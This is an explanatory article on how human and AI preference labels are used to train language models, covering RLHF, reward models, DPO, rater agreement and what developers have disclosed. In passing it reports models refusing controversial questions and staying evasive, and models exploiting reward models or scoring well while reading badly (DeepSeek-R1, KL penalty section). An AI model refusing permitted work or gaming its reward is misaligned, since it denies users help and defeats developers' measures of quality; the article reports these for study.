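# Human and AI preference labels in training frontier language models: where each is reliable

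## How preference labels are used to train a language model

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers turn that network into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. They use preference labels in this second phase. A preference label records a judgment that one answer to a prompt is better than another. The judgment can come from a person (a human label) or from another language model (an AI label). According to a common summary, AI models label most of the data, and people label the cases that are safety-critical, rare or subjective.

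A language model that has only been pretrained continues text instead of replying to it. The post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this by comparing two models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with only pretraining, answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain and parts of a calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

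### From one comparison to a trained model

In another prompt from Lambert's book, a user says they are panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer briskly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across. A labeller reads both and records which is better, for example the second, warmer one. Many labelling interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually discard the strength and keep the direction. Meta used the strength in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The label ranks the two answers even if both are wrong, so it does not show that the chosen one is good.

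*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT and later, with slight changes in data collection, for ChatGPT. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model first learned to imitate demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs.

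Those pairs train the reward model, a language model whose final layer developers have replaced so that it outputs a single number, the score. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, which gives each answer a hidden score and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If it scores the warm answer 1.1 points above the brisk one, the warm answer's chance is 75%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. For each labelled pair, the training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1.1, the penalty is 0.29 if the labeller picked the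 warm answer and 1.39 if they picked the brisk one, and the less likely choice changes the scores more. Lambert treats the formula as only a useful approximation of human preference. It has one score per answer, so a labeller's genuine preference for brisk advice counts as noise.

In the last stage the labellers drop out. The model writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (in InstructGPT's case proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty:

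score − β × log(probability of the answer under the model in training / its probability under the starting model)

The penalty, known as the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the model for drifting from where it started, and β sets its strength. Developers need it because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those the labellers compared. If the model drifts far from such answers, training can lead it to produce text that scores well but reads badly. In OpenAI's tests, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on preference labels, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This training can also amplify mistakes in the labels. A quirk that recurs in them carries over into the reward model's scores, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards it on every prompt.

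### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the penalised objective above, which has a known best solution: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the score gives β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is very expensive to compute. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Developers can then train the model directly on labelled pairs, with the penalty

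−log σ( β × log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) )

where π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ its probability under the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. For the panicking presenter, each training step makes the warm answer more likely relative to the brisk one, and the step is larger when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. As Lambert notes, the probability of both answers often falls, with the rejected one falling further.

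Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did at least as well as PPO in the original tests on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert judges from later comparisons that DPO and its variants are "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but developers still use them widely because they are simple. Both approaches use the same kind of data, a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer.

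### Who supplies the label, and the price

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful answers. Developers now mostly buy labels from vendors who manage such workforces. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a small contract that costs around $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data useful only for calibration. The same vendors supply domain experts, but experts are scarcer, and buyers have to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. Chatbot users also provide labels when they choose between two answers or click a thumbs-up button. Some companies train on these labels, while others use them only to compare models.

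The fourth source is an AI judge, a language model that a developer asks to compare or score answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the judge works from a written list of principles. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, a lecture from his 2026 course, Lambert roughly estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to over $10 per prompt and an AI label less than $0.01, so the human label costs at least 100 times as much. His figures do not separate experts from other labellers, though experts presumably cost near the top of the range or above it. A user's click carries no labelling fee, but the developer pays to generate the second answer and has little control over how carefully the user reads.

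### Why the answers should come from the model in training

Labels also become less useful as the model changes. Once training has made the model warm towards nervous presenters, another label preferring a warm answer to a brisk one teaches it little, and a label comparing two warm answers is more useful. Practitioners therefore try to collect labels "on-policy", meaning on answers from the model in training or a closely related one. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that new comparisons of the current model's answers expose ranking failures that a fixed set misses.

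Meta kept collecting new preference labels as it trained its Llama models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches of human labels, with over a million comparisons between answers sampled from successively better models. As the models improved, labellers marked a much larger share of pairs as negligibly different or unsure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, with new labels in each. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels gathered so far but used only the latest batches for DPO.

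Experimental support for this practice is mixed, and Lambert himself calls the need for on-policy data "not well documented". In its favour, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models mismatched to the model in training, or to its prompts, could score well on a benchmark and still lag when used in PPO. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained two multilingual models with DPO and found that pairs drawn from each model's own answers helped more than pairs that used answers from elsewhere.

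*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the better source of answer pairs varied by model and by stage of training. The researchers labelled every pair with the same automatic preference model, so that only the source of the answers varied. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat a reference, correcting for length. Llama-3-8B gained 9.5 points from pairs of its own answers and 3.1 from a fixed set written by other models, while Zephyr-7B gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed set. After training on the fixed set, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from its own answers but only 3.0 from more of the fixed set. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got slightly worse when trained first on its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied answers early in training and high-quality ones later.

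*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) provides a different kind of evidence against the rule. Its pairs came from small, weak models, yet an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained on them averaged 0.4 points higher than the version trained on Tülu 3's own, much more carefully made preference data. The paper's explanation is that a model learns mostly from the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair. Lambert reports that two openly released 2025 models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, used pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. The labels in these pairs depend only on which model wrote each answer, so nobody has to compare the answers.

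All these experiments used small models. On-policy labels look most valuable for a model that is already good, as frontier models are late in post-training, but applying the finding to frontier models is an extrapolation. If it holds, it favours AI labels, because a developer who trains in rounds needs new labels for each one. An AI judge can start on a new batch the same day, while a vendor's experts may not be available until next month.

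### Tasks that need no preference label

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer by running code against tests or comparing a final number with the known solution. The result serves directly as the reward. Lambert and colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made it famous in 2025. R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. According to Lambert, developers have since dramatically increased the amount of computing they put into post-training.

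Automatic checks can also produce preference pairs. In mathematics, a correct solution becomes the chosen answer and an incorrect one becomes the rejected answer. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with the constraint and once without it, then labels the poem written with the constraint as chosen. This check covers only the letter g, and no test exists for whether an answer has steadied a nervous speaker. For tasks between these extremes, developers use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that an AI judge uses to score an answer. As checkable tasks take up more of training, preference labels are increasingly left with the tasks where judgment is hard to replace and hard to verify.

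### Measuring agreement between raters

When there is no way to check a label, the usual evidence that it is sound is that different raters agree on it. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none of it. Their reward models predicted the first group's choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with one another.

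Percentage agreement misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose two raters each label 100 items as safe or unsafe, each call 90 of them safe, and agree on 90. Then both said safe on 85 items and both said unsafe on 5, and on the remaining 10 they split. Of the 15 items that either rater thought unsafe, they agreed on a third. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters with the same habits would reach by chance:

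kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends this to any number of raters and to graded scales.

After correcting for chance, 90% agreement on safety labels, 73% on pairs and 60% on sets of four can all reflect nearly the same level of agreement. When raters choose between two answers and lean towards neither position, chance agreement is 50%, so the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers corrects to 0.45. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers picking the best of four answers agreed about 60% of the time. Chance agreement in that case is 25%, so the corrected value is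 0.47. The correction can also widen the gap between two figures. Annotators for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons, which correct to 0.40 and 0.72 if chance agreement is 50%.

Agreement also depends on which pairs the raters see. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest, where a person had written one of them. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. If agreement falls from one batch of labels to the next, the reason may only be that the model has improved and its answers are harder to tell apart.

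## What developers have disclosed about who labels what

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA and DeepSeek have each published at least one paper explaining where the preference labels for a particular model came from. They divided the labeling between people and models in quite different ways. In Anthropic's split, the best known, people judged ordinary helpfulness and a model judged harm, which is nearly the reverse of the common summary. Most of these papers date from before 2025 and describe models that the companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of how the practice developed than of current practice.

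### InstructGPT, with people throughout

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI's contractors supplied every preference label. They also wrote the first prompts, because few customers sent plain GPT-3 the kind of instruction OpenAI wanted to train on. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some paired an instruction with worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access. Once customers could try early versions of the model online, most new prompts came from them. The contractors sorted these by type. About 46% were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% were requests for brainstorming. The contractors also ranked the answers and later judged the finished models against GPT-3.

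The contractors' labels also covered harm, but when a user requested something potentially harmful, OpenAI's instructions for training labels put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, OpenAI instead put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues say they prioritized helpfulness in training because any other rule would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

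Earlier in the project, labellers had also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. OpenAI dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or gave harmful advice. So although people labelled every kind of case for InstructGPT, their rankings are weak evidence of how well people judge safety when a developer asks them to put it first.

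### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first large preference dataset, also from 2022, used crowdworkers for both helpfulness and harm. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes Anthropic's rule for cleaning the data, which was to keep a comparison only if the worker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, and to weight all the remaining comparisons equally. Anthropic first trained its reward models on data from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes as labels. Meta reused the crowdworkers' comparisons for *Llama 2*, counting 122,387 on helpfulness and 43,966 on harm.

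Crowdworkers labeling for harm rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried using no human harm labels. They wrote a constitution, a list of 16 principles about harm, and had a language model apply it. They hoped this would also make the aims of training easier to understand, since nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of separate labels. Anthropic would also be able to change those aims without collecting a new set of human labels.

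In the first stage, a model rewrites its own harmful answers. Anthropic took a model that it had trained with human labels to be helpful and nothing else, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When told to identify what is harmful in its reply, the model answers that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the reply, it advises the user against the hacking. Anthropic generated four such revisions per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. It then trained a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

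Large models revised their responses about as well without the critiques, many of which were inaccurate or overstated. Anthropic still kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

The second stage produces the preference labels. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. An AI judge then receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle, and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). In the basic version, the judge is a model with only pretraining. One of the principles is to choose the less harmful answer, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

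Anthropic trained the reward model on the probability the judge assigned to each letter, rather than only on the letter it chose. If the judge assigns 70% to (A), the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when (A) scores 0.85 points above (B). An all-or-nothing label for (A) would keep pushing the two scores apart. The graded labels gave much better results.

Anthropic also let the judge reason in writing before it answered. This made large judges more accurate, but it also pushed their probabilities close to 0% or 100%, since the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. At 60%, the reward model is trained toward a score gap of only 0.41. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

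Anthropic trained the final reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so AI supplied 57% of the labels. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it could have mixed human and AI labels in both areas, but used only AI labels for harm to demonstrate the technique. The strict split therefore does not show that Anthropic thought this was the best way to train a product.

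People also did more of the work on harmlessness than the phrase "without any human labels" suggests. Researchers chose and wrote the principles in what they call an ad hoc way. They also wrote the worked examples that showed the judge its task. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts while trying to bait a model into bad behaviour, and a model generated the other 140,335 from examples. Crowdworkers then judged the finished models, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness.

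In those comparisons, the constitutional model was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than a model trained on human harm labels. But the test probably favoured the AI labels. Anthropic told the workers making the comparisons to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. It hadn't given that instruction to the workers who made the older harm labels, and it suspects that training on those labels made the other model evasive. Some of the gain may therefore come from better instructions, which Anthropic could also have given to human labellers.

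Too much training on the AI labels caused different faults. The model became overly harsh with users who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, though it judged this by reading samples and did not measure the effect.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta kept using people for preference labels and gave models much of the other work. For Llama 2 (2023), contractors first wrote full answers for the model to imitate, and Meta stopped after collecting 27,540. It had closely checked 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones, so it decided to put more of the contractors' effort into comparing answers.

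Contractors labelled helpfulness and safety separately, under different guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. For safety, they concentrated on adversarial prompts, which are written to trick the model into misbehaving. They chose the better answer and also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was, so contractors were choosing the better of two unsafe answers.

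Meta excluded any pair in which a labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also think the safer answer was better. Llama 2's safety labels are therefore an incomplete record of what people preferred, even though people made them.

Meta's contractors made 1,418,091 comparisons across helpfulness and safety, and its reward models also learned from a further 1.5 million in public datasets, including Anthropic's. *Llama 2* also reports results for GPT-4 as a judge, but uses its choices only as a baseline for these reward models. GPT-4 picked the same answer as the contractors in 58.6% of Meta's helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of its safety pairs. Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models agreed with the contractors on 63.2% and 64.5% of those pairs, respectively, but had the advantage of training on labels from the same project.

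People again supplied the preference labels for Llama 3 (2024). General English made up 82% of the comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. Meta gives these shares but not the total number of comparisons, and none of the four categories is safety. The contractors held conversations with the models and compared two replies at each turn. Sometimes they also improved the preferred reply, by editing it or telling the model what to fix, which gave a ranking of three replies. As Llama 3 got better, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at areas where the model lagged.

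AI judgments played a large part in the rest of Llama 3's post-training. Most of the training data came from models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. To build the set of answers that Llama 3 would imitate, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. It then scored the examples with both the reward model and Llama 3 itself. The two scores often disagreed, and Meta kept any example that was in the top quarter by reward-model score or got full marks from Llama 3. For general English, Llama 3 graded accuracy, instruction-following and tone.

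For some of the coding data, earlier versions of Llama 3 graded each answer on correctness and style, and Meta kept only the answers that passed both. This initially made the trained model worse, because the filter removed too many of the hard problems. Meta fixed this by revising answers to some of the hardest problems until they passed. An AI judge used as a filter can therefore change which problems a model is trained on, even when people supply all the preference labels.

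### Nemotron-4 340B and DeepSeek-R1

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated items in post-training, and its automatic pipeline produced over 98% of the data. Half of the human-annotated items were examples for the model to imitate. The other half came from HelpSteer2, a dataset NVIDIA used to train a reward model that scores answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

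The 98% covers prompts and answers as well as labels. NVIDIA also added several public datasets, at least one with human annotations, and its count of 20,000 seems to leave these datasets out.

NVIDIA labelled its synthetic preference pairs in three ways. Where a prompt had a known answer or a program could check the responses, it used that answer or program to choose the label. For other prompts, it first used a language model as judge, asking twice with the answers in swapped order and keeping the pair only if both verdicts matched. It later switched to its own reward model, which had done better on a public benchmark. The difference was largest on chat comparisons where the two answers are hard to tell apart, with the reward model right 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

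That reward model was trained on the 10,000 HelpSteer2 items. NVIDIA was in effect extending a small set of human judgments to a much larger set of answers, so even the model's labels depended on what the human annotators had valued. NVIDIA also removed potentially unsafe user prompts from the data for imitation but left them in the preference data, so that the model could learn to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. The same automatic judges apparently labelled the answers to those prompts.

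*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used its general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to make the helpfulness labels for its reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 wrote its own answer to the user's question, compared the two candidates with it, corrected any mistakes, and chose one of five verdicts, ranging from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better" with a tie in the middle. DeepSeek repeated each comparison four times, randomly choosing which answer came first, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

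DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety, using answers to 106,000 prompts. Each answer was labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, rather than compared with other answers. DeepSeek does not say in its description of this dataset whether people or a model labeled the answers. The safety reward model scored R1's entire output, including the reasoning, whereas the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary.

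DeepSeek limited how much these reward models could influence R1. It used fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics, coding and logic. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because with more steps R1 was liable to exploit the reward models. People worked mainly on the examples that R1 learned to imitate. Annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote further examples to match, and people checked the language model's versions.

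### The common summary against the record

The table sets out the six accounts. Its last column names something that each leaves open.

| Model | Source | Judged by people | Judged by AI | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts | No preference labels | How often harm decided a ranking |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Bai and colleagues | 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness | 182,831 comparisons on harm | Whether a mixture in both areas would work better |
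| Llama 2 (2023) | *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 comparisons on helpfulness and safety | None of Meta's own comparisons | How much the public datasets shaped the reward models |
| Llama 3 (2024) | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Preference comparisons in six rounds | Selection and filtering of answers to imitate | The total number of comparisons |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* | About 10,000 items behind the reward model | Synthetic pairs that had no checkable answer | How much of the "98%" consists of labels |
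| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | *DeepSeek-R1* | Checks on examples to imitate | 66,000 pairs on helpfulness | Who marked the answers to 106,000 safety prompts |

The claim that AI labels most of the data is true of Nemotron-4 and DeepSeek's helpfulness pairs, and narrowly true of Constitutional AI. It is false for InstructGPT and both Llama models, if "data" means preference labels. The later models use AI more, but Llama 3 is an exception, and these are only six models from companies that chose to publish. The claim also doesn't account for tasks that need no preference label. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used about 80,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, science and logic, whose answers could be checked automatically, and 66,000 general ones.

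The disclosures on safety only partly support the summary. Llama 2 supports it best, since contractors labelled safety as a separate task. InstructGPT offers weaker support, because OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first. Anthropic used an AI judge to label harm, NVIDIA apparently did the same, and DeepSeek has not made clear whether it used people or AI. OpenAI has since described both AI grading against safety rules and a network of clinicians, so a single company may use AI for one kind of safety question and people for another.

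None of the six papers describes reserving rare cases for people. The closest example is Meta giving contractors harder prompts in areas where Llama 3 lagged, though those areas were not necessarily rare. In coding, Meta had models write problems on unusual topics, which is roughly the opposite of the prediction in the summary. Meta valued synthetic data partly because annotators' expertise did not limit such data.

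Both people and models have labelled subjective cases. The reward model that scored R1's creative writing and role-play was trained on DeepSeek-V3's judgments, and DeepSeek-V3's instructions for judging mention creativity and novelty. Llama 3 graded examples for tone. For Anthropic and Meta, people judged the helpfulness of open-ended answers, which is often a matter of taste, but they judged factual answers in the same batches. The best support for the summary here comes from DeepSeek, which says it used human annotation to create examples for tasks without a reliable reward signal and kept reinforcement learning on those tasks short. Those annotators supplied or checked answers rather than labelling preferences.

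In these papers, the division of work between people and models follows the stage of work more closely than the type of case. People wrote the principles and guidelines, supplied an initial set of labels or examples, and checked some of the results, while models produced large amounts of data. The exceptions are InstructGPT and Llama 2, where people also produced the large amounts of data. In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course, Lambert similarly describes human data as generally seeding the initial progress and synthetic data as scaling it up.

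### What is known about current models

No comparable account of the overall split exists for the newest models. Lambert writes in his book that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models "is unknown", and adds in his lecture slides that no study has mapped the balance across all domains. He also writes in the slides that AI feedback eventually became the default in this kind of training, but that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat", an advantage that rivals would struggle to copy. Both could be true if laboratories use AI labels for volume and pay for human labels where they think those give them an edge, but this is an inference that nobody outside the laboratories can check.

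Lambert is unsure what the moat consists of. It may lie partly in the prompts a company holds, or in the signals users give unintentionally. Both would be valuable even to a company that used an AI judge for every comparison, so a laboratory's secrecy about its human data is poor evidence of how many human labels it uses.

Developers also keep preference data secret because vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to release it, according to Lambert. As of 2026, he knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human preference datasets released for a model.

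Evidence from vendors is also hard to use. Lambert reports that some vendors have named companies as customers without ever having worked for them. Buyers probably spend millions of dollars on labels that never reach a final model, so even an accurate figure for a laboratory's spending would not show how many human labels it trained on.

Because human labels are expensive, many teams new to this kind of training use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead. Open researchers therefore have much more experience with AI labels than with carefully managed human ones, and a frontier laboratory could know a good deal about the value of human labels that nobody has published.

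In 2022, Anthropic published a method that split labeling between humans and AI, and tested it on models of up to 52 billion parameters. People often cite this split as the way Claude learns, but the publication doesn't establish that. Anthropic still uses a constitution, but Lambert says its methods have shifted substantially since the early Claude models, so the 2022 disclosure may not describe current training.

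Some newer methods use AI feedback without producing a preference label, which also makes it harder to ask who labels what. In on-policy distillation, the model in training writes an answer, and a teacher model scores each word or word fragment by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Lambert lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) among the models trained this way. The company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and used an AI judge during training to check the model's work for common bugs. When the judge found one, it inserted a hint, and Cursor trained the model to continue without the hint as it would have with it.

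The work people do in training is also changing. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a product head at the data vendor Scale AI, who says that more than half of the company's training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is a vendor's account of its own business, and it does not establish who labels preferences for any model. But much of the work he describes is building practice environments, such as an imitation banking website where a model can attempt a task. The people who build these environments shape what a model learns without choosing between two answers, so a count of human and AI labels would leave out their contribution.

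## Random and systematic error in human and AI labels

Practitioners have a rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI labels. In Lambert's wording, human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". Averaging many labels reduces noise, which is random error that varies from label to label, but not bias, which is systematic error that recurs on the same kind of item. In his lecture, Lambert says he heard the rule in early debates about AI feedback, and he supports it with intuition rather than measurement.

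The rule is an argument for human labels based on four claims: people's mistakes are mostly random, random mistakes do little harm once there are enough labels, an AI judge repeats its mistakes, and training on repeated mistakes makes them worse. The claim about training has good experimental support. The claim that people's mistakes are mostly random is the weakest.

### What a majority vote can fix

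Suppose people pick the worse answer on 25% of pairs, at random and independently. If a developer asks three people about each pair and takes the majority vote, the result is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. The probability of this is 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16%. Five votes reduce the error rate to about 10%, and nine to about 5%.

Suppose an AI judge is right on 90% of pairs and always wrong on the other 10%, because it picks the padded answer whenever one of the two is padded. One label from this judge is much more accurate than one from a person. But the judge gives the same verdict each time it is asked, so repeated labels leave its error at 10%. Combining votes from seven people brings the error down to about 7%, and seven is the smallest number of votes that beats the judge. At Lambert's estimated prices, those seven labels cost at least 700 times as much as one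 from the judge.

A developer can instead collect one label on each of many pairs and let the reward model average them. Say everyone would, on reflection, prefer the warm answer to the panicking presenter, but a quarter of the labels are slips. The slips narrow the gap the reward model learns between the two scores, but the warm answer still scores higher. The AI judge's mistakes, however, share a visible property, padding. The reward model can lower its penalty by scoring padding higher, so it learns the mistake as a rule and applies it to prompts that nobody labelled.

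### People make some of the same mistakes

The calculation for human votes assumes that labellers err independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of the pairs mislead everyone, and that each person errs independently on one in six of the rest. Each person is still wrong on 25% of pairs, but a majority of nine is now wrong on about 11%, slightly worse than the AI judge. Voting can even increase the error rate. If a pair would mislead 60% of labellers, a majority of nine gets it wrong 73% of the time.

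There are good reasons to expect labellers to share mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common faults in preference data that push labels in one direction, such as longer answers looking more helpful and fluent wrong answers winning. Labellers can also favour answers that agree with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that labellers who work under the same conditions may shift their judgments together, and hiring more of them would not cancel such a shift. That paper offers an argument and an audit method but does not measure the size of the effect.

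Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides a measurement, though on a different task. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics to convert a group of voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

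where k is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones across three datasets, which corresponds to correlations between about 0.16 and 0.08. Even this may flatter people. Kohli took the majority of the 100 labels as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

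Agreement between labellers also fails to reveal the mistakes they share. If InstructGPT's labellers erred independently on pairs with a right answer, their 72.6% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time. Shared mistakes raise agreement, so the true error rate could be higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in Anthropic's crowdworker data at 39%. It also finds noise in preference data whatever the source of the labels, and describes disagreement as greater on complex or ambiguous prompts. Errors concentrated on hard prompts are not fully random, because prompt difficulty predicts them.

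### The cost of random error

Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench, close to its score with clean labels. The score fell to 0.757 when half the labels were random and to 0.532, about chance level, when all of them were. In the same experiments, a systematic shift in the labels' calibration did almost no harm, which suggests that systematic error is not always more harmful than random error.

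*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in randomly selected pairs from the Anthropic data. This is harsher than randomising the labels, because a random label is sometimes right. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between chosen and rejected scores in one small reward model, and halving it in a larger one took 33%. With 10% swapped, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked accuracy alone would probably miss the damage.

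When half the labels were swapped at random, they carried no information, but the reward model's scores were still not random. The correlation between score and answer length was 0.39, up from 0.16 with unswapped labels. Random error had weakened the evidence about quality and left the reward model relying more on length. Noise in human labels can therefore cause bias in the reward model, which the rule of thumb does not account for.

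### Order, length and self-preference

AI judges are also less consistent than the rule suggests. Kohli asked nine of them, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench. All nine tended to prefer the first answer, labelled A, even though the prompt warned against this. If a developer asks about each pair once, in random order, this bias becomes random error, because an answer's position is then unrelated to its quality.

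The judge can be asked twice, with the order of the responses swapped. If it leans equally towards position A both times, averaging the two verdicts cancels the lean. DeepSeek averaged verdicts in roughly this way. NVIDIA instead dropped any pair with contradictory verdicts. This probably removed many of the hardest pairs from the training data, because a lean towards A is most likely to decide close comparisons.

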